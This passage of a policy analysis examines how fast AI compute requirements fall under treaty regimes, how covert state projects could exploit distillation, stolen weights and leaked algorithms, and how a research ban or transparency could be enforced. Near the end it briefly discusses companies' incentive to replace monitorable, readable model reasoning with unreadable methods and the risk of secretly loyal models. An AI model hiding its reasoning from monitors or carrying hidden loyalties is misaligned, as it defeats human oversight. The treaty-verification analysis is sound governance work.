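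In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach (2026) found that the contest entrants had cut training time about thirtyfold, almost entirely by doing fewer operations. The starting recipe resembles GPT-2's, so he spreads the gain over the seven years from 2019 to 2026 and gets 1.6× a year. His experiments with the LSTM and the Transformer imply nearly the same rate, 1.58×, for runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A rough allowance for better data raises the contest figure to 2.2× a year.

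The annual rate of improvement depends heavily on the start date. The entrants made their thirtyfold cut in about two years, which is more than 5× a year, but they presumably drew on methods that others had worked out since 2019. The contest's founder has warned that some of their tricks may work only at one model size. But Gundlach found no strong scale dependence among them, and the gains were slightly larger in small models than in large ones.

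Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested both kinds of method on small models of two sizes. The methods they expected to help at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×. Those they expected to need scale made the smaller models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones. The researchers conclude that restricting hardware would slow progress without stopping it.

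All of these models are tiny compared with anything a treaty would need to restrict. On MIRI's assumptions, the 16 H100s that anyone could keep undeclared under its draft could perform 10¹⁸ FLOP in about a minute. A covert project aiming for the 10²⁴ limit would use a million times the compute of the speedrun, and well above the 2023 budgets for which Gundlach and colleagues estimate gains in the thousands. It would be small next to a 2026 laboratory, but large enough to benefit from most of the documented scale-dependent methods. The 1.6× rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast its compute requirements would fall.

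### Better data

Better training data may help small projects the most. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, trained small models on combinations of recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025 and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data cut the compute needed by 12×, while switching recipes cut it by 3.7×. Changing both cut it by 1.57× a year. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can take in almost everything and still learn what is useful.

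Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found direct evidence for this. They compared a sample of Common Crawl, a huge scrape of the web, with five filtered versions of the same sample. The unfiltered sample was the worst of the six at low compute but the best at high compute. They estimate that using the whole 240-trillion-token collection without filtering could become the best choice at around 10³⁰ FLOP. That is a million times the MIRI limit, so filtering would still help any covert project of the kind considered here. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) also found that the best filter becomes looser as compute grows. At 10²³ FLOP, it still keeps only the top 10 or 30 percent of the text, depending on the dataset.

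Data's share of past progress is less clear. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) attributes most of the progress to data, though Millidge thinks algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, for instance through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Gundlach gives more weight to how developers use their data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times over, and he thinks better text alone would have reduced the compute needed by only 2× to 4×. He finds the case for data stronger on specialised tests such as advanced mathematics. A covert project would probably also want a model with a particular skill, so data chosen for that skill would be more valuable to it than the general figures suggest.

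Filtered public datasets are easy to copy and would be hard to withdraw under a treaty. Material that companies commission from human experts is harder to get. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including reinforcement learning environments. A government running a covert project might have to steal this material or pay for its own.

### Distillation and existing weights

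Distillation means training a model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. It can take far less compute than learning from ordinary text because the student draws on what the teacher has already learned. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

In 2025, DeepSeek similarly used outputs from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, to train smaller models that other companies had already built, including a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. These distilled models did better than small models that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

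The cost is easy to estimate. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists 804,745 training examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Sixteen H100s could do this training in under 15 hours, using less than a hundredth of the 10²³ FLOP that the MIRI draft would allow for post-training. This estimate leaves out the compute DeepSeek-R1 used to write the examples and the much larger amount Alibaba had already used to train the student model.

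Both omissions are reasonable for a treaty. If the teacher's outputs and the student's weights (the numbers training produced) already exist, a covert project doesn't need hidden chips to make them. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much compute as the MIRI limit, and its weights are public. Anyone who has them has a model of that quality without training one, even if algorithms improve slowly.

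Distillation has limits, however. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained student and teacher models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training only when the teacher already existed or had other uses, and when the student's compute stayed below a threshold that rises with its size. With enough compute, ordinary training always caught up. A better teacher did not always produce a better student, because a weak student could not imitate a much stronger teacher.

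In distillation, the student model learns to reproduce what the teacher would have written, so its error approaches the teacher's as it gets larger and sees more examples. Some students in these experiments beat their teachers, but the method itself does not supply abilities the teacher lacks. According to Ho, if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does not let anyone get higher capabilities from the same 10²⁵ FLOP.

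To go further, a project could take existing weights and apply reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests that the gains from this are also limited. It compared versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, giving each up to hundreds of attempts at a problem. Distillation from DeepSeek-R1 let the model solve problems it previously could not, while reinforcement learning mostly made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. DeepSeek also expects that going beyond current limits may take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

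That evidence is from small models in 2025, so basing a treaty on it would be risky. Patel and Han attribute many of the gains of the last two years to reinforcement learning. Forethought thinks the method works badly below a certain scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before there is anything to reward. A covert project that starts from the weights of a strong model avoids this problem.

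### What gets counted as algorithmic progress

In *The Nature of LLM Algorithmic Progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) sorts what people call algorithmic progress into five groups. His numbers are rough, since he has no experience training language models and says he wrote the piece quickly. The grouping is still useful because each kind of change affects a covert project differently.

| Kind of change | Byrnes's rough size | What it does for a covert project |
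|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | The Transformer, then perhaps 10× since 2018 | Reduces the FLOP needed, if the project knows the method |
| Ways of handling long texts | Important, but not quantified | Makes long tasks practical |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Perhaps 20× over a careless setup, 3× over a decent one | Gets more FLOP from each chip, up to a ceiling |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, but not quantified | Reduces the FLOP needed, if the project has the data or a teacher |
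| New kinds of training and use, such as reasoning and tools | Not measurable as efficiency | Adds abilities to existing weights |

Byrnes suspects that the higher estimates from industry count some gains twice. Suppose a company uses 60 percent of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and drops to 40 percent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. Its engineers then raise it back to 60 percent. The company might call this a 1.5× algorithmic gain, but the only lasting change is that it has more chips, which a separate estimate of compute growth already counts.

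The same error could occur in a treaty's calculations. In the formula for the number of chips, hardware tuning should be counted in u, the share of peak speed a run achieves, not in C. MIRI already assumes that u is 50 percent, so better tuning could at most halve the number of chips needed.

Byrnes also breaks down the fall in the cost of training GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train it in 2019, and a program called nanochat now matches it for $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. He guesses that cheaper hardware cut the cost by 6×, better learning algorithms by 5×, hardware tuning by 2.5× and better data by 8×. Only the algorithms and the data reduce C. Together they reduce it by 40×, or about 1.7× a year, compared with 2.5× a year for the cost.

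### Which rate suits which danger

A covert project that wants to repeat a known capability could still expect efficiency gains at the catch-up rate, about 10× a year in the middle case. The small experiments that found lower rates left out most of what such a project would use, including post-training and a teacher model to learn from. Part of the catch-up rate may depend on teachers that keep improving, but it is unclear how much. Ho is not sure that distillation and better data can explain the fastest estimates, because some of the studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress.

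A project that wants to go beyond the best existing model has nobody to copy. Suppose it has a hundredth of the compute used to train that model. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 10× a year, the project could catch up in two years. After that, it would depend on frontier progress. At the 1.6× to 2.2× a year that Gundlach measured, each further improvement equivalent to ten times the compute would take three to five years. Those rates come from pre-training at very small scale, so they are better treated as a slow case than as a forecast, and a learning method that needed radically less compute would make progress much faster.

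Existing weights could also shorten the first stage to almost nothing. A project with a stolen copy of the best model would start at the frontier and use its hidden chips for further training. Nobody has measured how fast the compute needed for that kind of training is falling, so inspectors could not safely assume the slow rate for a government that might have such a copy.

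## How fast would progress run if algorithmic research continued, slowed or stopped?

If algorithmic research continued, the compute needed for a given capability would probably keep falling by 3× to 10× a year. A cap on compute might slow the fall to about 1.6× a year, and an effective ban on the research might slow it to about 1.1×. The higher figures were measured in years when AI companies were hiring quickly and buying many more chips each year. A treaty would change that, so the rate under one depends on how much past progress came from people, how much from chips, and whether AI systems can now replace either.

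### What produces algorithmic progress

Researchers need compute to test whether a change to a model's design, data or training works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs and 90 percent went into experiments, meaning any training that did not directly shape a released model. Staff at the leading companies grew 2× to 3× a year between 2023 and 2025, and the total stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3× a year.

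Small experiments use little compute, but their results can mislead. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale and then fail at large scale. Other ideas look useless at small scale but work at large scale. Ho suggests that teaching a model as small as GPT-2 to reason through problems would probably have been a waste of time, though such training is very likely important at the scale of GPT-5. Large training runs are therefore part of the research, because developers learn from them which ideas scale.

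Companies also use compute to run AI systems that do some of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this use separately from training and experiments, and leaves open whether a shortage of compute for those two uses would slow progress. The distinction matters for a treaty because a limit on the size of training runs would still let a company use its other chips for small experiments or for AI systems that do research.

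### Returns to research effort

Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists describe how quickly this happens with a number called the returns to research effort, or r. When the total research effort to date in a field doubles, efficiency is multiplied by 2 to the power r, so it doubles if r = 1 and quadruples if r = 2.

Suppose a field has taken 1,000 researcher-years to reach its present efficiency and now employs 1,000 researchers. The table shows how long the next three doublings of efficiency would take. In the last column, AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of efficiency lets those chips run twice as many AI researchers.

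| r | Researcher-years needed for each doubling | Years, with 1,000 researchers throughout | Years, if the workforce doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,000, then 12,000, then 48,000 | 3, 12, 48 | 3, 6, 12 |
| 1 | 1,000, then 2,000, then 4,000 | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 410, then 590, then 830 | 0.41, 0.59, 0.83 | 0.41, 0.29, 0.21 |

With a fixed human workforce, progress slows down in every row. With automated research, it speeds up without any new chips if r is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1.

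The estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, largely because their inputs are so uncertain. If research effort has been growing steadily, r is roughly the logarithm of g divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. If effort has grown 3.3× a year, like the stock of chips, r is 0.9 for g = 3 and 1.9 for g = 10. If effort has only doubled each year, in line with a low estimate of staff growth, r is 1.6 for g = 3 and 3.3 for g = 10.

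In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on Ho and Parker Whitfill's analysis of three areas of AI research. The analysis's central estimates of r are between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90 percent intervals reach well below 1 (0.73 to 2.1, and 0.38 to 2.7), while the third starts just above it, at 1.07. The analysis measures research effort by counting the people who published papers in each area, which is a crude proxy for the effort inside a handful of secretive companies.

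For a treaty, the most important bias is that compute grew throughout the period these estimates cover, so some of the gains attributed to research effort may have come from larger training runs. Chan and colleagues conclude that r would be lower if compute were fixed or growing slowly. Most estimates also leave out improvements in post-training, and including them would raise r. Ho thinks that correcting the old 3× figure for algorithmic progress raises r several-fold, but that allowing for larger training runs lowers it again, and he can't say what the net effect is.

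In a worked example, Chan and colleagues assume that efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, that AI systems have taken over all the research, and that r equals the average of the central estimates. Each doubling then takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so what would originally have taken a year takes about five weeks. The calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. The acceleration also can't continue forever, because r has to fall below 1 as the field approaches physical limits.

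### Would a fixed amount of compute stop progress?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily researchers can substitute for compute. If substitution is easy, a larger or smarter workforce can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing its experiments more carefully. Otherwise, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research no matter how many researchers there are. Progress could then accelerate itself only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

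One study used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, so the study measured how far the companies shifted their spending towards it. This gave an estimate of the elasticity of substitution, where a value above 1 means that compute and researchers are substitutes and a value below 1 means that each needs the other. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that researchers can replace compute quite easily.

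They then measured compute instead by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Those models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

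So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited above, that 90 percent of compute went to experiments, implies that research compute was nine times training compute. Whitfill and Wu's results would be the same if their ratio was off by a constant factor. But if the true ratio changed over the decade, both of their estimates could be wrong. The one based on large experiments could be badly wrong, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

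The version that is pessimistic about speeding up research probably applies less under a treaty than to a company racing ahead, because it assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Under a cap on training runs, the largest permitted models would stop growing. A team trying to reach a fixed capability with less compute would also need less compute for each full-size test as its methods improved. A compute cap should therefore slow progress at the frontier more than the progress that shrinks the significant quantity.

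There is some evidence that methods can improve without larger training runs. Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had risen over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the companies still had more chips for experiments every year. Ho leans towards thinking that compute shortages would strongly constrain progress, but not enough to rule out a self-reinforcing acceleration.

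Progress could be limited by how much research can be done in parallel, as well as by chips. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that, contrary to the usual models, adding researchers can't make research arbitrarily fast. More chips allow more experiments at once, but some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Researchers also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as their numbers grow. AIs may be easier to coordinate than people, since copies of a model start with the same knowledge and can share everything they write, but Trammell expects them to face a limit too.

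Whether this limit prevents a runaway acceleration depends on how fast the tools for coordinating researchers improve. If the tools keep pace with the number of researchers, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, progress still accelerates, but later. If they improve even more slowly, automation may raise the rate of progress once without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell says researchers have barely studied this, and suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a task such as the NanoGPT speedrun to see when the extra agents stop helping.

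These limits are only partly good news for a treaty. If a million AI researchers are much less than a thousand times as productive as a thousand, a small covert project is at less of a disadvantage against a large laboratory.

### AI is already speeding up AI research

AI systems already do a large share of the work at the leading companies. Anthropic reported that the AI-written share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

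But a company can write much more code without making faster progress. The best evidence on progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3× or 3× would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

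*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But the estimate depends on the method. Different ways of analysing the test scores gave results from 1.1× to 2.9×, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4×. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

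If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, reductions that used to take two years would take one, so g would be squared. A g of 3 would become 9, and a g of 10 would become 100. With a speed-up of 1.7×, they would become about 6.5 and 50. Applying METR's figure to g is only approximate, because METR measured how fast one company's best models were improving, not how fast others could reproduce them. METR's figure also covers progress from every source, including compute, so if compute did not speed up, the algorithmic part must have sped up by more than the total.

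The acceleration may not sustain itself. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September, it would do so if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability scale raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. The estimate at the time was around 9 percent and rising. Also according to the paper, a spurt could run out if AI researchers can improve only part of the training process. If training consists of two processes that use equal compute, and they can improve only one, the total saving can never exceed a factor of two. Such a limit seems a real possibility, since AI systems do best on work with quick, clear results, and METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks of that kind.

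### Why the starting date matters

The AI Futures Project, whose Plan A would let compute grow while holding back algorithmic progress, treats METR's findings as a reason for urgency. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer that AI is now speeding up progress by 1.7×. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's own model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November 2026.

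All the contributors to the update now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. Their simpler extrapolations, from short trends at very few companies, give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These dates would be later if the true speed-up were closer to the 1.4× that METR found across all developers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets METR's report much as the AI Futures Project does. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the company's own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much.

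A later treaty would start from better algorithms. At g = 10, each year of delay cuts the compute needed for a given dangerous capability when the treaty takes effect by a factor of ten. This part of the damage is easy to calculate, and negotiators could allow for it by setting a lower starting tolerance, if inspectors could still enforce it.

Delay also affects progress after the treaty starts, because AI systems that can already do research would still exist. The MIRI draft, for example, would leave existing models in use. If those models can do algorithmic research well, anyone with their weights and the chips to run them can continue the research without recruiting scientists who might reveal it. Lifland and colleagues expect that if companies train a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it and perhaps the weights too.

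By Chan and colleagues' figures, OpenAI can generate around 10¹³ tokens a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that take up to a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI researchers, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more compute to run than current systems. A covert project with a thousandth of OpenAI's capacity could then run about 20,000 of them, while the leading companies today employ thousands of human researchers. The project would still need chips for experiments, and Trammell's limits would still apply. A treaty that started before such models existed would avoid this problem, provided it also stopped anyone from training them.

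### Working factors for three regimes

To calculate how the significant quantity falls over a treaty's life, we need a value of g for each policy. The ranges below are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Regime | Working g | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Research continues | 3 (slow case) and 10 (middle case) | 2 to 50, or higher with automated research |
| A cap on compute slows research | 1.6 | 1.2 to 5 |
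| An effective ban | 1.1 | 1.0 to 1.5 |

If research continues, the measurements of catch-up progress give a slow case of 3 and a middle case of 10. Both assume that staff and chips keep growing at roughly their past rates, which may not last even without a treaty. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that if larger clusters take longer to build, companies may struggle to get enough compute for the experiments that lead to new algorithms. The greater danger is that progress will be faster than these cases assume. The measurements behind them stop before 2026, so they miss most of the acceleration that METR found, and a speed-up of 1.7× would raise the middle case from 10 to 50. If advances in research began to speed up further research, no constant g would describe the progress.

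The 1.6× figure for a compute cap comes from the study of progress in small models at a fixed scale. A cap would end the gains from applying known methods in ever larger runs, but researchers could still make gains at a constant size.

This is thin support, but the definition of r allows a separate check. Suppose total research effort, including experiments, tripled every year before the treaty and then stayed at its last yearly level. If the last year before the treaty counts as 1 unit, all effort through that year totals 1.5 units. The first year under the cap raises the total to 2.5, a factor of 1.67, and each later year raises it by a smaller factor. If r is 1, g falls from 3 before the treaty to 1.67 in the first year and averages 1.3 over five years. If r is 2, g falls from 9 to 2.8 in the first year and averages 1.8 over five years. A constant 1.6 is between the two averages, but it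 is probably too low at the beginning and too high after a decade, when the yearly factor would be only 1.1 or 1.2.

The check holds only if research effort stays level. Capping only the size of training runs would leave companies free to buy more chips for small experiments. Better algorithms could also let a fixed number of chips run more AI systems that do research. The NanoGPT speedrun has progressed at more than 5× a year, so 5 is a sensible upper end for the range. Treaty designers who want to count on 1.6 would have to limit research compute as well as training runs.

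No measurement supports the 1.1× figure for a ban. It allows for ideas that were published before the ban but not yet fully used, and for work that continues in secret. By the same arithmetic, secret research would have to continue at 24 percent of the pre-ban level if r is 1, or 9 percent if r is 2, to sustain 1.1× a year for ten years. A ban that let this much research continue would be leaky, so 1.1× is a fairly cautious figure over a decade.

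The factor of 1.1 is less cautious over the first few years, because leftover ideas would probably produce most of their gains early on. A state that secretly kept up a third of the former effort could achieve algorithmic progress of 1.2× to 1.5× in the first year. The factor also assumes that research needs people whom a government can find and stop. If the ban came after AI systems had become capable researchers, and a covert project had a copy of one, 1.6 would be a safer choice than 1.1.

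## Can a treaty keep new algorithms from being found and from spreading?

A treaty could probably slow the search for new algorithms greatly, but it could not reliably stop a good one from spreading once somebody had found it. Of the two most detailed proposals, the MIRI draft would ban the research so that there would be few new algorithms to spread. Plan A would let research continue at a slower pace and publish most of the results, partly because its designers expect them to leak anyway.

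### The research ban in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but give three reasons for doing it here. First, if the compute needed kept falling threefold a year, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could. Second, progress can come in sudden jumps, and inspectors might get little warning of the next one. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed by 7.2× in one step, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Third, AI that did not use deep learning might need so little compute that limits on chips would have little effect.

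Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. It lists four kinds of work:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- ways of training a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits
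- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to allow under monitoring and which to prohibit. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and would have to stop anyone in their jurisdiction from doing it.

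MIRI's earlier, broader version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, restricted any improvement to the capability or efficiency of frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The newer wording spares more legitimate work but leaves a gap. Ten improvements that each made training 20 percent more efficient would together cut the compute needed about sixfold, though none would be dramatic alone. To close the gap, officials would have to judge whole lines of research, not only single results.

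A list of approved techniques would back up the ban. Inspectors would approve a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only if every technique in its code was on the list. The technical body could add to the list, so it might come to include methods newer than the treaty. But Scher and colleagues want to keep novel methods off it, and they would treat a novel method in somebody's code as evidence of illegal research.

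This rule matters because a covert project would want to use declared chips as well as hidden ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a project that finds a better method in a small secret data centre and then wants a large monitored cluster for the main training run. If inspectors recognised the method as new, they could refuse permission. The rule does not constrain a project that has enough hidden chips for the whole job, so it does not stop the significant quantity from falling.

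### How inspectors would check

Scher lists 28 measures that could help enforce a research ban, and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best ways to find secret projects. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft would also offer asylum to informants and their families. At companies that declare themselves, AI systems could screen code for banned research and detect users who ask AI models to do it. Inspectors could also interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and track where former AI researchers work.

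It helps that few people can do this research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to building frontier models. Tens of millions of people know the basics of AI, but most of them could not advance the frontier.

As worded, the draft would let either the United States or China block an inspection of a suspicious site of its own. A government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's Executive Council, but the council would decide by consensus, and its first members would be those two countries. The earlier version required only a majority of a 15-member council. Under the newer one, each of the two governments would depend heavily on its own intelligence services to detect violations by the other, though the draft forbids them to interfere with each other's satellites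 and similar monitoring methods.

Scher guesses that criminal penalties, stigma and a loss of investment would cut frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level. By the previous section's arithmetic, research at 10 percent would sustain algorithmic progress of about 1.05× to 1.1× a year over a decade, which is consistent with the working factor for an effective ban. Scher calls the guess speculative, and it assumes that researchers fear punishment. A government that secretly ordered the research would protect its researchers from it.

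### Plan A's slower, public research

Because algorithms spread, unlike chips, Plan A would have American and Chinese regulators limit how fast companies improved their algorithms, so that most progress came from larger training runs. The regulators would also steer research, where possible, towards advances that are hard to pass on, such as huge collections of reinforcement learning environments, software designed around particular hardware, and methods that help only in very large runs.

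Holding algorithmic progress to a set pace could be very difficult. One commenter on the plan imagined an Indian company publishing a paper about a dataset that makes its AI smoother to use. Academics notice that the model also seems smarter, but standard tests don't show it, and the paper is too vague for anyone to reconstruct what the company did. Regulators in other countries would have little evidence for a complaint. Partly for such reasons, some people who favour a slowdown would rather restrict the supply of chips and leave research alone.

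The AI Futures Project proposes making the research visible. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists greater transparency among the plan's main methods, along with slower research and a wider spread of power between companies and countries. The group considers four ways to decide who gets to see what.

It most favours total research transparency, which would make nearly all code, documentation and experiments public. Anyone could buy computing time in the research data centres and run the same experiments as a company's own researchers. Model weights and much of the training data would stay inside the data centres, protected by a limit of about one megabyte a second on outgoing data. At that speed, a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take almost 12 days to copy out, even using the whole connection, but a short file explaining a new algorithm would take less than a second.

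Under filtered transparency, researchers would work inside a guarded site alongside American and Chinese auditors. Reports could leave once both sides had approved and partly redacted them, and weights could go to the data centres that serve customers. Researchers could also go home, and the AI Futures Project expects most leaks to happen that way. A stricter option, algorithmic security, would prevent this by keeping the researchers and auditors on site and cutting off their outside communication.

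The remaining option is to shut down all AI research that needs a lot of compute, much as MIRI proposes. That research would then produce no new algorithms that could leak, but the shutdown would also rule out new models, so it belongs to a different plan.

The group's best guess is that about 67 percent of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects under total transparency, 47 percent under filtered transparency and 14 percent under algorithmic security. The first figure is below 100 percent because some progress consists of large datasets, which would be harder to take than ideas. The group calls these numbers very rough, says its members are not security experts, and does not say how long the leaks would take. The ranking of the three options is much more believable than the exact percentages.

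### What a leak is worth to a covert project

Efficiency gains multiply, so the simplest way to use these percentages is to apply them to the logarithm of progress. If permitted research cuts the compute needed by a factor of g each year, and a share L of that progress leaks, then

covert project's yearly factor = gᴸ

If permitted research cuts the compute needed threefold a year and 67 percent of that progress leaks, the compute a covert project needs falls by a factor of 3^0.67, or about 2.1, each year. This assumes that leaks are immediate and that the project makes no discoveries of its own. Its own discoveries would raise the figure. A constant delay in leaks would leave the yearly rate unchanged but keep the project behind by a fixed amount of time.

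| Progress in permitted research | Covert project, 67% leaks | Covert project, 47% leaks | Covert project, 14% leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× a year | 1.4× | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 3× a year | 2.1× | 1.7× | 1.2× |
| 10× a year | 4.7× | 3.0× | 1.4× |

Slowing research can limit a covert project's gains more than hiding the research. A covert project would gain 1.4× a year from fully public research that advanced at 1.6× a year, but 1.7× from filtered research that advanced at 3×. This supports the AI Futures Project's main reply to worries about leaks, which is that regulators should prevent most new algorithms from being developed. If regulators failed to slow research and it advanced at 10× a year, however, total transparency would give a covert project more than three times the yearly gain it would get under algorithmic security.

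Secrecy would reduce leaks at any speed, so the group needs another reason to prefer openness. Its main reason is that it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If research were secret, the officials deciding whether a model was safe would have to rely on experts from the companies they were regulating. Public research would let academics and rival companies look for mistakes in a company's safety argument.

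Openness would also weaken the incentive to race. Today's AI models do much of their reasoning in readable text, which makes them easier to monitor. Each company has an incentive to find a more powerful but unreadable method before its competitors do. That incentive would be much weaker if competitors could watch the work and copy the result immediately, though being first might still be worth something. Public records would also make it harder for a company or government to train a model to be secretly loyal to it.

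An evaluator at METR, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports this case from experience. When METR assessed the risks at several AI companies, it had to justify each question in advance and could not ask open-ended ones, such as how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to checking a building's security without blueprints, by asking the owner about unlocked doors. The evaluator would welcome total transparency but expects governments to settle for less, because companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. The AI Futures Project expects both the companies and the United States to object, and adds that companies might avoid safety research if they had to publish embarrassing results.

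### Researchers can remember ideas

Both designs have to cope with people being able to carry an algorithm out of a building in their heads. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted 20 experts in AI and security for the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* and identified 44 ways for an attacker to get hold of such ideas.

They find that an idea is easier to protect when it is complicated, when few people need it for their work, when it is stored in few places, and when outsiders can't infer it from the finished product. A training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is hard to steal by memorizing it. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the model. By contrast, competitors could easily see that reasoning models worked, and they began building their own.

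The most valuable ideas are not especially easy to protect. The Transformer's central mechanism is simple enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call. The experts also considered spies and careless employees a serious threat even when the attacker had few resources, and technical security alone does little to stop either.

The usual defence is to divide knowledge so that few people have all of it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection. The lowest two are already close to good industry practice. The highest two involve isolated and shielded buildings, government vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to, and companies might need government help to reach those levels. These measures slow research, which is a serious drawback for a company but might suit a treaty meant to slow research anyway.

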